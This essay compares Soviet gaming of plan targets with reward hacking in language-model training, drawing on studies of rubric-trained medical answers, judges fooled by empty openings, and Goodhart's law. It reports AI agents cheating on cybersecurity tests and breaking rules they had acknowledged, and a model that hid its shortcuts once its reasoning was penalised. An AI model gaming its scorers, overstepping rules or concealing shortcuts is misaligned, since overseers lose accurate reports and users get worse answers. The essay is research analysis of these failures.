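Most of the rubrics' weight, 90.2%, went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as naming three symptoms or advising the reader to see a doctor. Another 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding faults, such as false statements. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the fault-avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

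Safety disclaimers increased the most. The policy met 25.6% of the criteria for them before training and 60.4% afterwards, but its safety rating did not improve. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, just as the Ukrainian school managers' recommendations fitted every lesson. The advice is still good for some patients, so it is formalism only where it replaces a warning that the particular patient needed.

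The policy had no access to the rubric when it answered, so it could not select only the facts that would earn credit, but it could raise its expected score by including more facts. This explanation fits the figures, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that they found correlations and did not rerun the training with different weights.

The comparison without the rubric had its own bias. The researchers instructed the outside models to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a defensible view of medical advice, but it favours the original model's style. No panel of doctors made the overall comparison, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting.

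*Eat Your Precision* reports the same pattern and proposes a remedy. In the runs that *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes, coverage of the rubric soon reached its ceiling, while answers got longer and won fewer comparisons against the original model. The proposed reward combines coverage with precision, which is roughly the share of an answer's content that belongs there. In its simplest form, the reward is

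2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

A bloated answer with 0.9 coverage and 0.3 precision would score 0.45, while a tighter one with 0.7 for both would score 0.70. If the score measured only coverage, the bloated answer would rank higher.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step to make stock tricks less reliable. One such trick is opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized". Dropout can stop a policy from relying on one easy criterion, but it cannot add criteria missing from the rubric.

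The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* takes a more favourable view of rubrics, arguing that gaming often happens because developers compress a complicated goal into one number, and that explicit criteria leave fewer loopholes. Gunjal and colleagues' results support this, since their rubrics beat a single rating even on multiple-choice questions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained policy with the original model, not with one trained on a single rating. Training on rubrics can therefore work better than training on a single rating and still produce worse answers than the original model.

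### A judge that has the correct answer

A model judge can mark a wrong response correct even when it is given a reference solution to compare it with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking them correct.

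The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B passed the words "Thought process:" 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 less than 1%. Even a blank space or a colon sometimes passed. Larger judges were not always harder to fool, since Qwen2.5-72B passed "Thought process:" on 67% of the questions and its 7B version on only 12%.

These responses contain no work, so neither taste nor a weak policy can explain the result. The problem is also among the easier ones to fix. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as incorrect and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges almost never passed an empty response, including kinds that were not in the added examples, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on real answers.

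Many of the questions were school mathematics, where a program could often have compared the final answers. Because a model judged the answers instead, a checkable task behaved like a hard-to-score one.

### Cheating where a program can check

Automatic checks do not stop gaming either. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its tests of AI agents. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule, and it had not prompted any model to cheat. AISI used another language model to check records of the agents' actions, and it treats the counts as minimums because this monitor can miss cases.

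Every frontier model that AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity exercises, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but treated its own case as an exception.

NIST, the American standards agency, describes a related problem it calls solution contamination. This happens when an agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have and would not have in the real situation the test imitates. The solution passes, but the agent may lack the skill the test was designed to measure. NIST had people confirm each successful case it reported.

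Checkable tasks and tasks graded by rubric are difficult to compare because gaming looks so different in each. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts open rule-breaking on checkable tasks with the sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness that rubrics encourage. To study the second kind of gaming, it deliberately builds biases into a judge and observes how a policy learns to exploit them.

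None of these studies applies the same audit measure to both easily checked and hard-to-score tasks. Comparing a count of runs with cheating to a share of false rubric credits would not show which sort of task has more gaming, because they are different quantities. Gaming is also easier to detect when it breaks a written rule, as when an agent opens a forbidden file and leaves a record, than when it adds three unnecessary paragraphs to an essay.

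## Which predictions hold and where the comparison breaks

The table sets each of the six predictions against the evidence from both systems.

| Prediction | Soviet evidence | Model evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effort moves to what the score counts | Hospitals gained beds while almost half had no hot water | A medical policy trained on rubrics became more complete and less accurate | Supported |
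| 2. The form of good work appears without its substance | School managers gave the same advice after every lesson | A policy learned to write only openings such as "Solution" | Supported |
| 3. The gap between score and quality grows with pressure | Nobody repeated an independent test over the decades | Scores kept rising after quality had peaked | Supported for models |
| 4. The gap is larger where quality is harder to check | Factories gamed their targets too | Models cheat on tasks with automatic checks too | Mixed |
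| 5. Added criteria move the gaming and do not end it | Projects replaced complexes, and schools reported gophers | Retraining reward models against vagueness made them worse on lists | Mixed |
| 6. Punishing a visible sign hides the practice | Heads who refused failing marks got fewer failing marks | A model discussed its shortcuts less but went on taking them | Supported by one training run |

General theory already implied that effort would shift towards whatever is scored. The Soviet record is more useful for understanding work that meets the measure but has little substance. School managers' stock advice, for example, closely resembles a trained model's advice to see a doctor.

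The ratchet effect, in which factory directors held back output to avoid a harder target, should be rare in ordinary training. Bevan and Hood point out that holding back makes sense only for managers who expect to be in the same post when the new target arrives. The training procedure that Baldo and colleagues used also raises its standard as the policy improves, because it compares each answer with the policy's current average. But it reinforces the answers that beat that average, so a mediocre answer is not reinforced for making the next comparison easier. A policy would hold back for this reason only if it could foresee its later training and act on that.

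The evidence on pressure is much better for models, although it has exceptions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites an earlier study in which pursuing hand-built proxy rewards led to gaming in five of nine settings. The paper also warns that true reward can rise alongside the proxy and then collapse suddenly, so a developer may not see the gap widen gradually.

Economists who studied Soviet industry disagreed about whether pressure increased falsification. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed a law of "equal cheating". He saw no reason why managers would falsify more in one year than in another, so growth rates could be sound even if every year's output figure was too high. Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield suspected that harder plans led to more false reports. Harrison (2010) writes in *Forging Success* that nobody tested Nove's law against hard evidence.

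The best-known scandal fits Grossman and Shenfield's suspicion. In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, made ambitious promises, and other regions followed. The regions slaughtered livestock, including horses, on a huge scale. Officials counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces, and they also counted deliveries that had not yet taken place. The fraud became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. *Scandal in Riazan* describes heavier pressure to over-report under Khrushchev, but calls the scale of this fraud unusual even for his time. Larionov's recklessness may therefore explain as much of the fraud as the pressure does.

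### Hard to check or easy to count

The Riazan affair fits poorly with the idea that gaming is most common where measurement is hard, because meat is easy to weigh. There were many other such cases. Soviet managers used the word *pripiski* for goods that existed only in the plan report. After a secret decree against the practice in July 1946, courts held 160 trials between October and the following June. Prosecutors charged 249 people in the first four months, and the courts convicted 242 of them. These numbers depend on whom the authorities chose to pursue, so they show that the practice existed but not how common it was.

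Measurement did limit how much factories could cheat. In interviews that Harrison reviews, emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy mostly described small deceptions as normal and large ones as dangerous. If a factory reported goods it had not made, there was often a buyer waiting for them who would notice at once, so the factory needed the buyer to collude. A teacher who raised a 2 to a 3 did not have this problem, because the pupil, the teacher and the head all preferred the 3.

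Output could be easy to count even when its quality was hard to check. *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022) points out that quotas set the total output of steel or bread without specifying quality, so a director could make more of a worse product. Directors also had more to lose than teachers, which makes factories and schools harder to compare. By Joseph Berliner's figures, a director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary.

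Comparisons between kinds of AI task are also confounded, because the scorer differs as well as the kind of quality. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains that developers use people's preferences to judge poems and tests to check programs. More gaming on poems could therefore result from a badly trained reward model, and a better one might remove it.

A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes how much the scorer can check. Two experiments come close to this. Fluri and colleagues' policy became more accurate when it and the reward model could read the full story, but not when the researchers shortened the text. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the share of false credits grew with a weak judge but not with a strong one. Both results favour the prediction, although Fluri and colleagues also changed what the policy could read.

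These experiments support a narrower claim than the encyclopedia's contrast between clinics and steelworks. The amount of gaming depends on what a particular scorer can verify, and the subject of the work is only a rough guide to that. Models tried to cheat even on the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercises, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

It is still unknown whether models game the scoring of essays more than the scoring of programs. A researcher could train one copy of a policy on the correct answers to mathematics problems and another on the scores of a judge that reads only the written solutions, then mark both copies against the correct answers. The difference would measure how much weaker checking lowers accuracy in mathematics. The same experiment would not work for essays because they have no answer key.

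### New criteria and hidden signs

A story from colonial Hanoi shows how changing a criterion can change the way people game it without stopping them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in 1902 paid for dead rats, then for tails alone when the corpses became a nuisance. People soon noticed live rats without tails in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money. When the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

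Similarly, when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had found, the next policy still gamed it. But new criteria sometimes work. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges rejected kinds of empty answers that were not in the added examples, and Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics produced better models than a single rating did. A correction may be more likely to last when it targets something that is always bad, such as an answer with no content. Lists, by contrast, are good in moderation, so a reward model that learns to penalize them can make new mistakes.

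Written criteria can also make a test easier to game. In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Haig observes that students who demand exact curricula and "objective" marking get more opportunity to learn to the test. In another, Higgins and colleagues describe "proxy pruning", in which people discard measures that are hard to read or communicate, even if these captured the goal better than the ones they keep.

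The direct evidence for the last prediction is an accident at Google, which the company described in October 2026. Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly dropped by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a closer test than any Soviet case, but it is only one run.

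### Differences that should reduce gaming

Some of what looks like gaming in Soviet schools and hospitals was obedience. The party wanted doctors to attend political meetings and pupils to work in the fields, so a hospital or school that lost hours to these activities was not exploiting a flaw in its score. Anyone who counts those hours as gaming will overestimate how much gaming to expect from models.

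Developers can have competing goals too, and what counts as failure depends on the goal. Nonacs, commenting on John and colleagues' article, argued that some of their examples would not be failures if the goal were understood correctly. John and colleagues replied that proxy failure is always relative to a chosen goal, and that failure at one level can be success at another. If a company mainly wanted people to keep using a chatbot, flattery could serve that goal while failing a person who needed honest advice.

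Training partly avoids the Soviet problem of self-reporting. A hospital counted its own bed-days, but a reward model scores the answer itself. A policy cannot easily get credit for a paragraph it did not write, so this kind of falsification should be rarer. The protection is weaker when the judge is unreliable, and a third of the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments were for things the answers did not state. It is also weaker when an agent works for hours and then reports that its tests passed, if the reward model is given only the report.

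Soviet superiors had their own reasons to accept false figures. According to Harrison, Stalin tried to counter this by making a few agencies, including the party's control commission, responsible for telling the truth. But the commission weighed an offence against the offender's political value. Colleagues and superiors often retaliated against people who exposed fraud. In 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that the campaign against *pripiski* concentrated on "petty targets" and weakened as the target became more important.

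A reward model gains nothing when a policy scores well, so the training run lacks the gaming that arises when evaluators benefit from high scores. That gaming can return when people decide whether to release the model, as when OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than its expert testers' unease about GPT-4o.

Soviet leaders also often knew the truth, as the health ministers' memoranda show, so better measures might have changed little. A developer who does not know that a policy has become worse has more to gain from an audit measure.

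Shortages also lowered the quality of Soviet care, regardless of what officials measured. A hospital with no hot water would have had infections even under a perfect scoring system, so not all of the decline in quality should count as an effect of proxies. This is another reason the Soviet record overstates how much gaming to expect from models.

But shortage could also cause gaming. Riazan could not produce the meat Larionov had promised, so its officials could meet the target only on paper. A model is in a similar position when it cannot do a task honestly, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with shortened stories. On such tasks, models may be at least as prone to gaming as the Soviet case suggests.

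### Differences that should increase gaming

Bevan and Hood divide people who work under targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the official goals but game the targets if they have reason and opportunity, and "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate the data to conceal what they do. Their example of saints is St George's, a London hospital trust that twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative.

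A target system depends on enough people being, and remaining, saints or honest triers. Bevan and Hood worry that honest people will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming the targets. Doctors and teachers are somewhat protected against this because they formed their standards in training and among colleagues, and can keep them when the score rewards something else, as did the teachers who stuck to arithmetic under the project method.

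A policy is more likely to game a flawed score than a Soviet hospital with the same score, because the policy has no separate standards that training leaves unchanged. It starts with habits learned from human writing, some of it by conscientious doctors and teachers, and a drift penalty can slow the loss of those habits. But when a padded answer scores above average, training makes the policy more likely to pad.

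Training also involves trying far more possibilities. One of Baldo and colleagues' runs produced 102,400 answers, while a hospital director could try only a few ways of raising bed-days in a year and would avoid any that might cause a scandal. John and colleagues argue that such a search doesn't require deliberate gaming, because even random variation will eventually find the easiest way to raise a proxy, whatever the effect on the goal.

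How much harm a wider search does depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, then quality falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring options. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the two reward models they tested, so this worst case is not inevitable.

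The philosopher Neth gives two reasons in *Against Proxy Optimization* why proxy failure matters especially for AI. Training already optimizes proxies very hard, and will probably optimize them harder as computing power grows. A single system may also serve people all over the world. A flaw in ChatGPT's behavior can reach hundreds of millions of people in a week, whereas bad practice at a Soviet clinic affected the patients in its district.

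### Stopping and starting again

Unlike Soviet ministers, developers can undo what they have done. If an audit measure falls, they can go back to an earlier copy of the policy. The Central Committee could abolish the project method after two years, but it could not restore the schooling that pupils had missed in that time.

Neth calls a strategy of this kind "chill optimization". The developer pursues the best available proxy and watches only whether true quality is rising or falling. When quality falls, the developer stops, looks for a better proxy and starts again. This takes much less information than measuring quality exactly. Neth notes a similar proposal for early stopping in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). But he warns that the strategy may never reach the best outcome and may not improve anything, since quality could fall from the first step.

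It also depends on an audit measure that can detect the fall, and Liu and colleagues' gold model could not. Repeated use can weaken even a good audit measure. If a developer trains 20 versions of a policy and releases the one with the best audit score, that is best-of-20 selection, and some of the winner's advantage may come from errors in the audit. The developer could check for this with a second audit measure that was not used to choose the winner.

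This difference should make lasting gaming less likely than the Soviet case suggests, provided the developer checks for gaming and is willing to drop a failing target. Some Soviet officials could also have dropped a failing target, but the contests lasted until 1987.

### A theory of proxy failure

The comparison would be stronger if Soviet hospitals and reward models were two examples of one general process. John and colleagues propose such a process for governments, markets, machine learning, brains and evolution. In each, a "regulator" with a goal uses a proxy to reward or select "agents". The regulator may be a ministry, a training procedure or a population of peahens choosing mates.

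They argue that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal. Regulators use proxies anyway because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence and have to rank their options.

A proxy can be gamed without any intention to cheat. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and one researcher counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13. The newborns race to the teats, and their speed serves as a proxy for health. They are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weaker newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival. If John and colleagues are right, the fact that Soviet teachers had motives, while policies trained against a reward model may not, doesn't undermine the comparison.

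Their theory also suggests why Soviet institutions would be an extreme case. A company whose internal targets drift too far from what customers want may lose money and go bankrupt, which limits how long the targets can mislead its managers. Soviet ministries did not face this limit. AI companies do face it because users can leave, but users may also stay because the model flatters them. John and colleagues accept that profit is also a proxy and can fail.

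Thirty-five authors published 20 commentaries on the article, and John and colleagues considered their main proposition confirmed. But agreement among commentators does not test the proposition, and John and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that failure becomes more likely as systems become more complex. Some commentators objected to the article's language. Pernu thought that words such as "goal" and "agent" were misleading in a fully general account, and wanted to describe everything as control systems. John and colleagues replied that a controller's target state is the same thing as a goal.

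They also reported worrying, before they published, that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing". The Soviet comparison faces the same danger, because a process that covers opossums, peacocks and hospitals cannot by itself show which hospital practices will have a counterpart in a language model.

### Whether the Soviet case adds anything

Someone who accepts the general theory could still argue that the Soviet case is unnecessary, because a developer who knows the existing literature already has the main lesson. The Soviet Union is one of many examples, and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes an existing classification of proxy failures into four types,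 including breakdown at extreme values and deliberate gaming. The warning in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* against optimising a proxy too far comes from economics.

Theory can also predict when pursuing a proxy will do harm, which an example cannot. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only if some neglected quality can fall low enough. The theorem also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

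In Neth's simplest example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and neither can fall below zero. Limited resources mean that 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Fully optimizing the proxy always produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss only if the starting total was higher than that.

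| Starting point | True value at the start | True value at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Neth therefore proposes a condition he calls "Actual Balance". It holds if the world already has some of a neglected quality, and losing all of it would leave things worse than they are now, no matter what else improved. Under this condition, pursuing the proxy far enough must end in a net loss. The result does not show how soon the loss begins.

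The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* reaches a similar view through the story of a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners counted nails. If the factory's mould is far too large, a smaller one gives both more nails and better nails, so the count is a good guide. The harm begins once the factory has made every improvement that raises both number and quality, because it can then make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. This fits Soviet hospitals, which badly needed more beds in 1957 but by 1988 needed hot water more than beds. But the argument works just as well for an imaginary factory, so it supports the view that the history is unnecessary.

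This argument refutes much of the comparison. The features particular to the Soviet system, such as shortage and self-reporting, are the ones that apply least to model training.

The Soviet record also shows strategic interaction, which Neth acknowledges his model leaves out. Most reward-model experiments hold the scorer and its owners fixed and observe the policy. Soviet evidence also covers the people who set the scores, read them and decided whether to believe them. Dairi's school heads wanted marks inflated, and the health ministry kept counting beds after its own ministers had described an emergency. Watve, another commentator on John and colleagues' article, uses the term "proxy complementarity" for cases in which several groups benefit from gaming the same proxy. His example is academic journals and the researchers who publish in them, but it also applies to the pupil, the teacher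 and the head who all wanted a 3.

This could help predict what AI companies do with a flattering score, as distinct from what a policy does to obtain one. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two governments that ignored bad news, and companies face competitors, customers and courts that Soviet ministries did not.

### Earlier comparisons of Soviet planning with AI

Writers on AI have often used Soviet examples, usually factory stories told as illustrations. The entry *Goodhart's Law*, from a reference site for people who work on AI alignment, describes a shoe factory that made many tiny shoes because planners counted shoes. John and colleagues repeat a version of the nail story, which they call apocryphal, in which the factory produces a single immense nail after planners switch from counting nails to weighing them. These stories explain the idea well but are poor evidence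 of what happened, and the documented cases are less tidy.

Other writers compare AI with the planners instead of the factories. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes parallels between Soviet economic planning and modern data science, including a researcher's complaint that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes Victor Glushkov's 1962 proposal to the Soviet authorities for a nationwide computer network that would help allocate resources without market prices. It argues that even a superintelligence would need prices.

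*Planned Economies* (2021), a notebook by a self-described market socialist, divides the difficulties of planning into scale and objectives. Faster computers might help with scale, since the calculations get harder as the number of variables grows, but they would not settle what the plan should aim for. A developer who trains a policy on a proxy has the same problem with objectives, however much computing power is available.

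*Reward Hacking at the 1937 World's Fair* (2026) makes the most direct use of the machine-learning term "reward hacking", which means getting a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. The essay applies the term to the fascist and communist states, which outshone Britain and the United States at the Paris exhibition of 1937 but did not last. According to a newspaper report of the time, most French editors passed over the American pavilion "in polite silence".

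A reader who replied to *Reward Hacking at the 1937 World's Fair* objected that the term "reward hacking" did not fit, because it was unclear what the reward was, who the agents were, or whether they had obtained much of it. The term fits Soviet schools better than it fits the pavilions. In the schools, the reward was the approval of superiors, the agents were teachers and school heads, and they obtained a pass rate of virtually 99%.
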